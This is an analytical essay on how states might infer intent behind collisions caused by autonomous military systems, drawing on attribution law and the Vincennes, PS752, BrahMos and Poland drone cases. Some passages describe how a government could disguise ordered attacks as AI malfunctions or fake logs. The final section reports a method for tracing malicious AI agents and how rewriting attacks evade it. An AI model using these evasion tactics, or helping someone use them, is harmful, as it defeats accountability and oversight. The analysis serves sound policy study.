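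Automation therefore strengthens A's threat but makes A's later signals less clear. In the first British survey, automation raised the perceived risk of a mistaken launch by more than 13 percentage points, although the MPs saw no significant difference. If B comes to believe that A's boats sometimes ram ships by mistake, A's admiral will find it harder to use a ramming as a warning, because B may blame the software.

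## What a finding of attribution reveals about intent

Suppose B's lawyers conclude, a few hours after the collision, that the ramming was legally A's act. B's analysts have put the chance that someone with authority in A ordered it at 20%, and B's prime minister wants to know whether the lawyers' conclusion should change that figure. It should do so only if the conclusion is more probable after a deliberate ramming than after an accidental one, which depends on the rule of attribution. (The probabilities, accident counts and costs in the examples below are all invented for illustration.)

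### How each rule affects B's estimate

If A's navy ran the boat, the ramming is A's act whether an admiral ordered it or the planning software chose it. Attribution is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and B's estimate stays at 20%. The same is true of ultra vires acts. A's orders do not affect attribution under Article 7, so B could win its case without anyone learning whether an order to ram existed. An authentic order to stay 500 metres away should lower B's estimate, but the finding that A is responsible despite that order gives B no further reason to change it.

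The one small exception is that a correct finding of attribution rules out a hijacking, because the ramming would not be A's act if an outsider had seized the controls. Suppose hijacking accounts for 5 of the 80 percentage points that B gives to unordered rammings. Removing them raises B's estimate that A ordered the ramming from 20% to 20 out of 95, or about 21%.

B learns more if a militia ran the boat, because attributing the collision to A then requires evidence of how closely A was involved. Under the effective control test, A must have directed the operation in which the collision happened. If A ordered the ramming, B might have a 50% chance of proving such direction. If A did not order it, A was probably not directing the patrol, and the chance might be 10%. Such proof is therefore five times as likely if A ordered the ramming, and obtaining it raises B's estimate that A did so to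 56%.

The table starts each row at 20% and assumes that B already knew who operated the boat.

| Finding | Probability if deliberate | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ramming was the act of A's navy, with or without orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| A had overall control of the militia | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 33% |
| A had effective control of the militia's patrol | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 56% |
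| B failed to prove effective control | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 12% |
| A breached its duty of due diligence over a private firm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 20% |

The 56% estimate depends heavily on how often A directs the militia's ordinary patrols. If A often does, B might be able to prove effective control after 40% of unordered rammings, and that finding would raise B's estimate only to 24%. In either case, B has proved only that A directed the patrol, and an officer who chose the route and the target may have wanted B's ship followed but not struck. Evidence of an instruction to ram would make B nearly certain, but a court can find effective control without such evidence.

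A failed claim doesn't clear A either. Chen and colleagues describe four standards of proof in international disputes, from merely indicative evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICJ has required something close to the highest standard for the gravest accusations. A court could therefore think it more likely than not that A directed the patrol and still reject B's claim.

A breach of due diligence is consistent with either an accident or a deliberate attack. A firm that nobody inspects probably has worse boats, which makes an accident more likely. But a government that had secretly asked the firm to ram B's ship would also have left the firm uninspected, and if B couldn't prove the request, due diligence might be its only remaining claim. Britain was in roughly this position in *Corfu Channel*, where it could not prove connivance but won on the failure to warn. The table gives the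 two explanations equal weight, but B might have reasons to favour one.

The downing of Flight MH17 shows that a finding of attribution can leave intent unresolved. To classify the conflict, a Dutch criminal court found in 2022 that Russia had overall control of the Donetsk separatists (District Court of The Hague, *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*). Several separatist leaders were Russian nationals, and some had a Russian military background. Just Security's *Dutch Court in Life Sentences* reports that the court also found daily contact between the Kremlin and the separatist leadership, and assumed that the missile's unidentified crew belonged to the Russian armed forces. These findings do not establish what the crew thought they were shooting at. The European Court of Human Rights addressed that question separately in 2025. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, it accepted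 that the crew had fired intentionally but had probably mistaken their target.

A court has to decide what a state intended only if the obligation requires intent, as some argue the ban on force does. Findings of intent may become rarer, since International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a growing reliance on objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability. If that continues, victims of AI accidents should find it easier to win their cases, and their adversaries' intentions will matter less.

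### The verdict and the evidence behind it

Legal findings also come too late to help in a crisis. The European Court held Russia responsible for MH17 almost eleven years after the crash, while B has a few hours to respond. Governments that act within hours can misidentify even the culprit. In 1998 the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, 2020).

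B should base its estimate on the evidence that a court would use. If B intercepts a message in which A's officers choose the militia's target, its analysts can raise their estimate immediately. When a court relies on the same message years later to find effective control, B learns nothing new about the ramming. Counting the message and the judgment separately would multiply the odds by 5 twice and raise B's estimate from 20% to 86% from one message. The judgment adds information only if the court saw something that B had not, such as A's control logs.

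A cover-up is also better evidence of who was involved than of what they intended. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025), the court held Russia responsible for additional suffering that its denials and obstruction of the investigations caused the victims' families. A government might obstruct an investigation to hide either a murder or a terrible mistake.

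B's government could announce its legal conclusion on the first day, without waiting for a court. Chen and colleagues note that officials who publicly attribute cyberattacks use phrases such as "highly likely" and "almost certain" to show how strong their evidence is. They found no government that accepts a legal duty to disclose that evidence, although Russia has said that states should not blame one another publicly without evidence. The announcement can't give B's own analysts any new evidence, and it may mislead the public, since "highly likely" normally describes confidence about who carried out an operation. If B's foreign minister says that A was almost certainly behind the ramming, many listeners will take this to mean that A almost certainly intended it.

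B could instead wait until it has proof that would satisfy a court. Baliga and colleagues warn that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence. Their model concerns which of several states carried out an attack, but the same problem can also arise when the question is intent. Suppose B retaliates whenever it thinks a ramming was more likely deliberate than not. In ten similar incidents, its analysts put the probability that A ordered the ramming at 60%, so B retaliates every time. A did order six of them. A new forensic method then proves that A ordered three of those six. A ordered only three of the other seven, or 43%, so B does not retaliate for any of the seven. B no longer punishes accidents, but it also leaves half of the deliberate rammings unpunished.

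### Would fewer accidents make intent easier to read?

The rules could also help B judge intent indirectly, by making accidents rarer. Suppose A's boats hit B's ships ten times a year, eight times by accident and twice on orders. Because A is responsible for all ten collisions, it has a reason to test its software and lock the distance limits. If accidents fall to two a year and deliberate rammings stay at two, the deliberate share rises from 20% to 50%. After any collision, B would then start from a 50% chance that it was deliberate, even though attributing the collision to A is not itself evidence of intent.

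This assumes that legal responsibility costs A enough to change what it does. If an accident causes 10 million in damage and B has a 20% chance of collecting the money, each accident costs A an expected 2 million in compensation. A safety programme that prevented six accidents a year would then save A 12 million. If the programme cost 15 million a year, A would not pay for it on legal grounds. At a 50% chance of collection, the programme would save 30 million and be worth buying. A has other reasons to avoid accidents, such as keeping its boats and staying out of a war, but those would exist without any rule of attribution.

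A could also limit its legal exposure by handing the patrols to a contractor. B's ships would be hit as often as before, but if B counted only the collisions legally attributable to A, it would think that accidents had become rare.

The assumption that deliberate rammings stay at two a year is doubtful, since A is responsible for those as well. If they fell to one every two years while accidents fell to two a year, the deliberate share would be back at 20%. The model in Baliga and colleagues gives a reason to expect some fall. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspect, so they attack more. Russian hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, because North Korea was already an obvious suspect. Frequent accidents could give A similar cover, which it would lose if they became rarer. The model also implies that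 fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence. An accident resembles a false alarm in that B may see an attack that nobody launched, although the damage to B's ship is real. Fewer accidents might therefore reduce deliberate rammings too, leaving their share below 50%.

B also has to know that the accident rate has fallen. It can count collisions, but it still can't reliably tell accidents from deliberate acts. A has the test results and maintenance records, but B may not believe what A publishes.

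If B does come to believe the 50% figure, the remaining accidents become more dangerous. Suppose B retaliates whenever it thinks the probability that a collision was deliberate is at least 50%. When A's boats had eight accidents a year, B started from a probability of 20% and, without further evidence, never retaliated. Now it would retaliate after all four collisions, including the two accidents, unless further evidence pointed towards an accident.

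### Staged accidents and plausible deniability

A government that wants to hit B's ship without starting a war can order the collision and call it a malfunction. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a Russian air defence system that shoots down a Turkish jet, after which Russia blames the targeting software and nobody can check the claim. In another scenario, an American drone and a Chinese air defence system destroy each other, along with the logs that might have recorded why either one fired.

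The Future of Life Institute quotes Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, as warning that states may blame malfunctioning systems instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. If A's navy ran the boat, this excuse would not prevent attribution, but it could help A politically, since B's allies may not want to punish A for what might have been a software fault.

Research on covert action mostly concerns deniability about who was responsible. *Covert Action Reconsidered* quotes the American statute that defines covert action as activity in which the role of the United States is not meant to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. In the 2000s, for example, American experts suspected the Chinese government of the Titan Rain hacking campaign, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that rogue Chinese civilians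 or another state framing China could have been responsible. A state that stages an accident with an autonomous boat can hide much less, admitting that the boat is its own and concealing only the order.

Hiding the order could become more useful as states find it harder to conceal their involvement. OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, describes an era of "open secrecy", in which American support for Syrian rebels was widely known and plausible deniability was something of a pretence. But hiding the order has risks. Somebody has to give it, somebody may have to change the software, and either could talk. It might be safer to give the boat a vague goal, such as discouraging B's ships from entering the strait, and leave unfixed the faults that make it cut in too close. There would then be no order to ram that anyone could leak, and the ramming would not count as deliberate by B's definition.

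B can allow for staged accidents, but doing so hurts honest governments. Suppose the boat wandered for an hour before the collision, as if a sensor had failed. If that happens before 80% of real accidents and only 10% of ordered rammings, B's estimate of the chance that A ordered the ramming should fall from 20% to 3%. But if A is known to stage accidents, the boat might wander before 60% of ordered rammings, and the same evidence would lower B's estimate only to 16%. A government whose sensor really had failed would then lose most of the benefit of showing it.

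A might even prepare its excuse in public. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2025) study the CIA operation that overthrew President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. They argue that a government can make its denials more plausible by publicizing its overt pressure on the target, because observers then have another explanation for the outcome. This can help even if the publicity invites scrutiny that makes exposure more likely. In a later draft, they report that American officials drew attention to their public measures to disclaim responsibility for the covert ones, and that observers at the time found the story convincing.

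A navy could adapt the tactic by publicising its boats' faults. It might announce a recall, invite foreign engineers to inspect the steering, and then order a ramming that looked like the result of the known defect. Joseph and Malis don't discuss this extension of the theory, and the inspectors might well find nothing wrong with the steering. But the tactic would use A's accident-prevention programme, which was supposed to make later collisions more revealing, to disguise a deliberate one.

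A can make its intent harder to infer by exercising less control over a militia. The 56% in the table is based on the assumption that B could prove effective control after half of the rammings that A ordered. If A knows that B will treat such a finding as a sign of intent, it can pass on a single verbal request and keep its officers away from the patrol. B's chance of proving effective control after a deliberate ramming might then fall to 10%, the same as after an accident, and B could no longer infer anything about intent from the finding. The request would still make the ramming A's act in law, because it is an instruction, but B would have to prove that the request was made.

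### Retaliation whatever the intent

B may decide not to investigate intent. Leys points out that a claim of malfunction can give leaders an excuse to back down, because "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." But he expects that some leaders would hold the weapon's owner responsible even for an accident, and would retaliate to protect their credibility. Experts who want to punish a rival for letting a machine decide would presumably also hold A responsible, since A chose to deploy the boat.

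*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) gives a formal argument for punishing a local authority without being able to observe whether it was at fault. In the model, a government relies on the authority to prevent disturbances such as riots or terrorism, but can't see how hard it is trying. Large disturbances are more likely when the authority is lazy, and the government's best policy is to respond to the largest ones with a costly but temporary intervention. The authority works hard to avoid this, so the government knows that the authority was doing its job before every disturbance it punishes. It punishes anyway, because otherwise the authority would stop trying.

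If B is the government in this model and A the authority, B should punish serious collisions even if it is sure that A was careful. B would then need to know only that a collision was attributable to A's navy, not whether A intended it. But the model's historical cases include Roman client states and the wars in Chechnya, in which one side was much stronger, whereas A has a navy and may treat the punishment as an attack. The model also leaves out the law, which does not allow B to use force merely to punish A.

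Non-forcible countermeasures fit the argument better. If A breached the 500-metre treaty, B may suspend a trade concession to press A to comply and make reparation, even if B thinks the ramming was probably an accident. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the European authors say that no fixed standard of proof for attribution applies outside the courts, but that a state that responds to the wrong culprit may itself break the law. The Chinese authors think some minimum standard must apply. On either view, B has to establish that A is responsible for the breach, which under this treaty does not require showing a motive.

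Baliga and colleagues recommend more restraint than a policy of punishing every collision. They find that a state able to commit to a policy in advance should sometimes retaliate less after attacks that are especially hard to attribute. This is largely because, in their model, the victim may retaliate against a state that had nothing to do with the attack, and threatening that state does little to deter the guilty one. In the other model, the victim knows which state to punish and is unsure only about that state's effort. B is closer to that position if the boat flew A's flag and carried A's hull number. It has more reason to wait if an AI agent broke into its port from rented servers, because it is then more likely to punish the wrong state.

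### Reading intent or repairing harm

The best argument for using the rules to infer intent is that they can affect A's behaviour over many years. Governments that expect to be responsible for their machines' mistakes have some reason to prevent them, and those that plead an excuse may have to disclose their logs. After twenty incidents, B could know how often A's boats fail and what a failure looks like, and could use better estimates in its calculation. A finding of effective control would also be useful evidence if A had made no effort to avoid such a finding.

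The opposing case is that the rules exist to stop wrongful acts and get damage repaired, and that they do this well because they disregard much of what B's analysts want to know. Under Article 7, victims do not have to prove whether an official acted on orders, so a finding of attribution under it reveals nothing about those orders. A rule that tracked intent closely would give B more information, but it would leave the crew of a ship rammed by accident with no claim for the collision itself. It would also give A a reason to hide its orders from the court as well as from B.

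The opposing case is stronger for a single collision. The long-run benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and they depend on A paying for its accidents and B learning how many there were. B's lawyers can demand reparation on the first day if they know the boat belonged to A's navy. B's analysts should leave their estimate at 20% until they have evidence about who chose the course.

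## Admitting, disowning and repairing an unintended act

B's analysts may learn more about intent from A's conduct in the days after the collision than from the lawyers' finding. A can apologise, pay for the damage, release the boat's logs and dismiss an officer, or it can deny that the boat was its own. International law requires some of these steps even if nobody intended the ramming, so B learns most from those that the law doesn't require.

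### Adopting someone else's act

If A's navy ran the boat, denying it doesn't change A's legal obligations, though it can change what people believe. In the International Law Commission's account, A becomes responsible as soon as the breach occurs, even if B makes no claim.

A state can, however, take on responsibility it didn't have. Under Article 11 of the ILC Articles, conduct that no other rule attributes to a state becomes its act if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The leading example is *Tehran Hostages* (ICJ 1980), which arose after militants seized the US embassy in November 1979. At first the seizure was not Iran's act, although Iran was in breach for failing to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy.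 The court held that this approval, and the decision to keep the hostages, turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of the Iranian state.

Suppose the private firm's boat rams B's ship and tows it into A's harbour. If A's foreign minister merely praises the firm, A has probably not adopted anything, because governments often endorse conduct in a general sense without accepting responsibility for it. If A orders the ship held until B gives up its claim to the strait, the detention becomes A's act, but the ramming might not, because a state can adopt part of what happened without adopting all of it. The Commission sees good reason to backdate an adoption that is clear and unqualified.

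Adopting an act shows what a government wants now, which may differ from what it wanted earlier. Khomeini's announcement didn't prove that Iran had planned the seizure. A state can even adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, if it clearly accepts responsibility.

Article 11 can also help a victim that cannot prove a state gave instructions. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires. Israel's foreign minister called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied her government's involvement, but Israel put Eichmann on trial. The Commission suggests that Israel may have adopted the capture as its own, in which case Argentina would not need to show who had sent the group. B could make the same argument if a militia captured one of its ships and A's navy kept the ship.

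### Stopping, promising and paying

Under Article 30, a responsible state must stop an ongoing wrongful act and, if the circumstances require them, offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. An assurance is normally a verbal promise, while a guarantee involves something more, such as preventive measures. In 1904, after Russian warships had fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank, Britain demanded "security against the recurrence of such intolerable incidents".

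The state must also make full reparation, which can take three forms:

- **Restitution** restores the earlier situation, for example by returning a captured ship.
- **Compensation** covers losses that can be valued in money, such as repairs and medical bills.
- **Satisfaction** addresses an affront to the state itself. It may consist of an acknowledgement, an apology, an inquiry into an accident, or disciplinary action against the people at fault.

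Compensation is meant to cover the damage, not to punish. If repairing B's ship costs 3 million, A owes 3 million whether an admiral ordered the ramming or the rudder jammed, so the size of the payment is weak evidence of intent.

Governments often pay *ex gratia*, as a favour and without admitting liability. The United States paid $4.5 million on this basis to the injured and the families of those killed when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Soviet Union paid Canada Can$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed, after the satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. Such payments can reach victims without years of litigation, but they leave open whether the payer broke the law, and B's public could see them as either a sign of remorse or hush money.

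### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US government was itself briefly mistaken about what had happened. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci recalls that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, called to say that the Navy had shot down an Iranian F-14 fighter. A couple of hours later, Crowe called back to say he was no longer sure.

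The United States admitted the shootdown the same day. President Reagan's statement expressed regret and promised a full investigation, but also called the firing "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Eight days later, the White House offered *ex gratia* payments to the families but denied any legal obligation to pay (Reagan Library, 1988).

The weapon system had not chosen the target. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data and that identifying an aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment". Crew members told the captain that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing, and the investigators could not fully explain why. Cox (2018), in *H-020-1*, a US Navy history, attributes the error to a reassigned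 track number. The captain asked about the airliner by its original number, which the computer had since given to an American jet descending far away, so he received an accurate report about the wrong plane.

Nobody on the Vincennes was punished. Defense Secretary Carlucci blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a gunfight. He withdrew a mild letter of censure for one officer, reasoning that no such letter could be "non-punitive" after so much publicity (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*). The captain later received a medal for his tour of duty.

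Iran rejected the American account from the start. Its foreign minister told the Security Council that the attack was "premeditated" (Los Angeles Times' *Jet Downing Was ‘Terrible Tragedy,’ Bush Tells U.N*), and The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported Khomeini's call for all-out war on America. No such war followed, and Iran and Iraq stopped fighting that August. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, has argued that Tehran took the shootdown as a signal that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. If he is right, the accident had the same effect on Iran as a deliberate threat.

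Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1989. In a pleading published by the court, the United States argued that it had promptly investigated, offered compensation and tried to prevent a recurrence. In February 1996, the ICJ (1996) recorded that the two governments had settled, ending the case. Under the ICJ's *Settlement Agreement*, the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims were to receive $61.8 million, or about $249,000 per victim, and the agreement set no legal precedent. The Independent's *Iran compensated for downing of plane* reported that Tehran announced a payment to Iran, while Washington said that Iran's government would get nothing.

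By then the American account had lost credibility on another point. Officials had said in 1988 that the *Vincennes* was in international waters, but in 1992 the Pentagon acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters for at least part of the incident (*Inquiry Into U.S. Account of Iran Jet Downing Sought*, Los Angeles Times, 1992). Cox notes that the government had removed this fact from the public version of its investigation. The omission gave Iranians a reason to wonder what else was missing, although the ship's position doesn't show that anyone meant to kill the passengers. According to Cox, Iranians still believe that the shootdown was deliberate.

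### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences expected retaliation. The crew of a mobile Tor missile unit mistook the airliner for an incoming cruise missile.

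For three days Iranian officials blamed a technical fault and denied that a missile was involved, while video of the strike circulated and Canada's prime minister said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, perhaps fired by mistake. On 11 January Iran admitted the shootdown and attributed it to human error. Its aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the missile unit without realigning it properly, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees, and that the operator had fired without the required approval.

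Iran offered $150,000 for each victim, and in 2023 a military court convicted ten people. Many of the families saw the trial as a sham that protected senior commanders.

A Canadian judge and a Canadian government team reached different conclusions about intent. In May 2021 the judge, ruling in Ontario in a civil case that Iran did not defend, found it more likely than not that the missiles were fired intentionally. A month later the government's forensic team reported no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, though it blamed senior Iranian officials for recklessness, including failing to close the airspace. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the ICJ in 2023.

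### India's missile and the drones over Poland

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military publicly described the intrusion the next day, before India had said anything about it. On 11 March India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. It expressed regret and ordered an inquiry.

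In August the inquiry blamed three officers for departing from procedure, rather than a technical malfunction, and the government dismissed them. When one of the officers challenged his dismissal in court in 2024, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation and called India's findings inadequate, but it did not retaliate. The US State Department said it had no sign that the launch was anything but an accident.

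On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland over roughly seven hours during an attack on Ukraine. Many were cheap decoys without explosives. Such drones fly a route that people program before launch, so no pilot had to steer them over the border. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several.

Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on Poland and offered to talk, while a Russian diplomat in Warsaw said nobody had proved the drones were Russian. The claim that the intrusion was an accident came mainly from Belarus, whose military said that electronic jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned Poland about them. Poland confirmed the warning but concluded that the intrusion was deliberate, citing the number of drones. President Trump suggested the intrusion could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister rejected this.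 Poland requested consultations with its NATO allies, who sent more aircraft and air defences to the region. NATO's secretary general called Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional.

Poland also had to correct its own account. Officials first said the drones had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki, but a minister later said that a missile from a Polish aircraft had probably hit it.

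| Case | Weapon and humans' part | First official account | Later disclosures | Payment or punishment | What the other side concluded and did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Ship's missiles; the captain ordered fire after his crew misread accurate data | Same day: defensive action against an apparent attacker | Crew errors within weeks; ship's presence in Iranian waters in 1992 | $61.8 million for Iranian victims' heirs; no punishment | Iran called it deliberate and sued; settled in 1996 |
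| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Mobile air defence unit; an operator fired without approval | Technical fault; human error admitted after three days | Misaligned unit, after six months | $150,000 offered per victim; ten convictions | Canadian findings conflicted on intent; four states sued |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Cruise missile; crew departed from procedure during maintenance | After two days: technical malfunction | Human error after five months; connectors in 2024 | Three officers dismissed; no known payment | Pakistan rejected the inquiry but did not retaliate |
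| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Drones on routes programmed before launch | No targets in Poland; origin disputed | None of substance from Russia | None known | Poland called it deliberate; NATO strengthened its defences |

### What made a claim of accident believable

Admitting an error quickly helped less than one might expect. The United States was the fastest to admit its error, but Iran never believed that it was one. Iran waited three days in 2020, yet Canada's prime minister raised the possibility of a mistake before Iran claimed one. An early admission is most useful when the other side doesn't yet have the facts. India and Iran both spoke after others had revealed the main facts, so their admissions showed only that denial had become difficult.

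Disclosing data seems to have mattered more, especially when the details were embarrassing and outsiders could check them. Iran's figure of 107 degrees explained how a plane leaving Tehran could have looked like a missile approaching it. Partial disclosure is riskier. The American report openly described the crew's confusion but omitted a fact about the ship's position, and that omission later discredited the whole account.

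Punishment shows that a government disapproves of what happened, or at least wants to appear to. India's dismissals did not satisfy Pakistan, which still wanted to know how a few officers could have launched a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour. A government that had ordered the act could also sacrifice a few junior officers. But punishing no one is harmful, and a medal for the captain must have looked to many Iranians like a reward.

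None of the four cases had an independent inquiry with full access to the responsible side's people and records. Under international rules on air accidents, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, so in 2020 Iran investigated itself. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that these rules will change after the victims' families campaigned for six and a half years. An inquiry that included outsiders would be more convincing, though a military may refuse to show them how its air defences work.

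The circumstances may have mattered more than anything the governments did afterwards. Iran had no obvious reason to destroy a plane carrying many of its own citizens, and a single unarmed missile would have been an odd way for India to attack. About 20 drones over seven hours are harder to explain as one fault, though jamming can affect many drones at once.

Four chosen cases cannot prove a pattern. They differ in the number of deaths, the weapons used and the hostility between the states, and any of these could explain the reactions. They are also famous, while an incident in which a government quietly apologised for a stray drone and its neighbour accepted may never have reached the newspapers.

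### What a good response is worth

An invented example shows how much A's response could change B's estimate. B initially believes there is a 20% chance that the ramming was deliberate. Suppose the probability that A promptly pays compensation and releases its data is 0.5 after an accident but only 0.1 after a deliberate ramming. If A does both, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and B's estimate falls to about 5%. If A does not do both, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and B's estimate rises to 31%.

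The result depends on a guilty government's reluctance to imitate an innocent one. Having to pay for repairs would not be enough to deter A, which will pay 3 million if it thinks that frightening B's ships out of the strait is worth 100 million. Releasing the data is riskier for a guilty government, because the data may contain the order. If A learned to produce convincing false logs, the probability that it would respond this way after a deliberate ramming might rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The same response would then lower B's estimate that the ramming was deliberate only to 17%.

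### When the fault lies in a model

In three of the four cases, investigators could identify a person who misread a screen, fired without approval or left a connector attached. If the patrol boat's planning software selected the ramming, everyone in A's navy may have followed the rules.

A could then punish the people who approved the software, if they ignored bad test results or skipped the tests. Otherwise, punishing them would look like scapegoating. Deleting the model punishes nobody, though it may be a sensible precaution. Keeping every boat with the same software in port until engineers had found the fault would be more convincing. A would lose its patrols in the strait, which a government that wanted the ramming would be reluctant to give up.

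Besides the boat's track, B would need the sensor readings, the orders from shore, the goal the officers had set and the exact version of the software. Investigators could then put the same decision to the same software again, which would be impossible with a human captain. If the model chose to ram in a third of the reruns without being ordered to, the claim of accident would be much more plausible. If it never did so in a thousand reruns, B would suspect that A had withheld an order or supplied a different version of the software.

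A successful rerun would show that the software could have chosen the collision by itself, but not that A was unaware of this. A might have trained the boat to block ships that pull away, or noticed the behavior and left it uncorrected, so B would also need the training and test records. A would have good reason to refuse B access, since anyone who can rerun the model can also look for ways to fool it. A neutral laboratory might examine the model for both sides, if they could agree on one.

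A promise of non-repetition also means something different when a model, rather than a careless captain, caused the collision. A can remove the captain, and its other captains are not necessarily careless, but every boat with a copy of the model may have the same fault. A single repair could fix the whole fleet. However, retraining might only stop the boats from ramming in conditions like those of the first collision, and a later update could bring the problem back.

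The law doesn't require a state to be certain that the act won't recur. In *LaGrand* (2001), after the United States had failed to tell German prisoners of their right to consular help, the ICJ accepted a US commitment to specific preventive measures as a sufficient general assurance. It also noted that a state may be unable to give a firm guarantee. A could honestly say that it can't give one for its software.

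B should therefore give more weight to restrictions that, like OpenAI's block on live internet access, do not depend on the model behaving well. A separate device that cuts the engine at 500 metres would be worth more than a promise to retrain. B could also watch whether A's boats stop at that distance. If one came to 300 metres a month later, B would know that the repair had failed or that A had switched it off.

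## Agreements and records that show a system's mandate

After the collision, B has to work out what A told its boat to do, but A controls most of the evidence. Under several proposals, A would create some of that evidence before the boat sails. A could agree with B on how its boats will behave, record who authorised each voyage and why, or build boats that refuse certain orders.

### Incident agreements

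In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In a 2021 paper for CNAS, a think tank in Washington, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain that it restricted dangerous manoeuvres and the harassment of ships, set up ways to announce naval movements, and provided for regular consultation. The agreement gave captains a shared standard for judging what the other side's ships did, without requiring either navy to disclose its orders.

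Horowitz and Scharre list similar measures for autonomous systems, as ideas to study rather than recommendations. States could agree on rules of the road for uncrewed vehicles, mark them to show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of certain areas. Officers could also have a direct line to the other military to ask why a vehicle was behaving as it was. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (March 2026) also describes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement as a forum for sharing information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could build on US–China talks about maritime incidents. The work is at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. One participant in a workshop for the project thought people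 had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

Suppose A and B agree that autonomous boats will stay 500 metres from other ships, show a particular light when nobody is steering, and broadcast a fault code if the steering fails. B's captain would know within seconds whether a boat was signalling that nobody was steering and whether it had reported a fault. A also couldn't describe a pass at 300 metres as normal seamanship. Lawfare argues more generally that lying about intent is easier where no rules of the road exist.

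The signs are easy to fake. An officer could steer the boat remotely with the autonomy light on, or order a ramming and have the boat broadcast the fault code, which would make the staged accident look more official. The signs reveal little secret information, though the light might help B's engineers find the boats that are easiest to fool.

A direct line also has limits, since a boat may keep coming after A has promised in good faith to call it off. CNAS points out that nobody can recall a vehicle that has lost its communications, and compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which was fought after a peace treaty was signed because news travelled slowly. A should therefore tell B in advance which boats it may be unable to reach.

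Such agreements can limit harm even when relations break down. The border agreements between India and China did not prevent the fighting of 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, as they had agreed in 1996 and 2005. CNAS thinks this restraint probably reduced the number of deaths.

### Tracing an agent to an account

An AI agent inside a port's network may carry no equivalent of a boat's hull number to identify its owner. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace agents that run on a model hosted by a company (the "vendor"). The vendor's logs link each use of the model to an account but don't show what the agent does elsewhere, while the victim can see the agent's actions but not the account. In the Hugging Face incident, the actions were linked to the account only when separate investigations at two companies connected.

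In the protocol, an authorised body, such as a police force, plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, notes when the agent does so, and asks vendors to search their logs around that moment. If the operator isn't trying to hide, an invented reference code is enough, because it will usually appear word for word in the log. A malicious operator can defeat this with software that rewrites everything before it reaches the model. In such cases, the body plants a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech, which can survive rewording.

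In tests on simulated conversations with five planted features, the vendor recovered 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. Rephrasing every message lowered the recovery rate to 83.1%. The rate fell to 19.2% when an operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote each one it found. The same attack on web pages lowered their recovery rate only to 93.9%, perhaps because pages repeat their purpose in many places.

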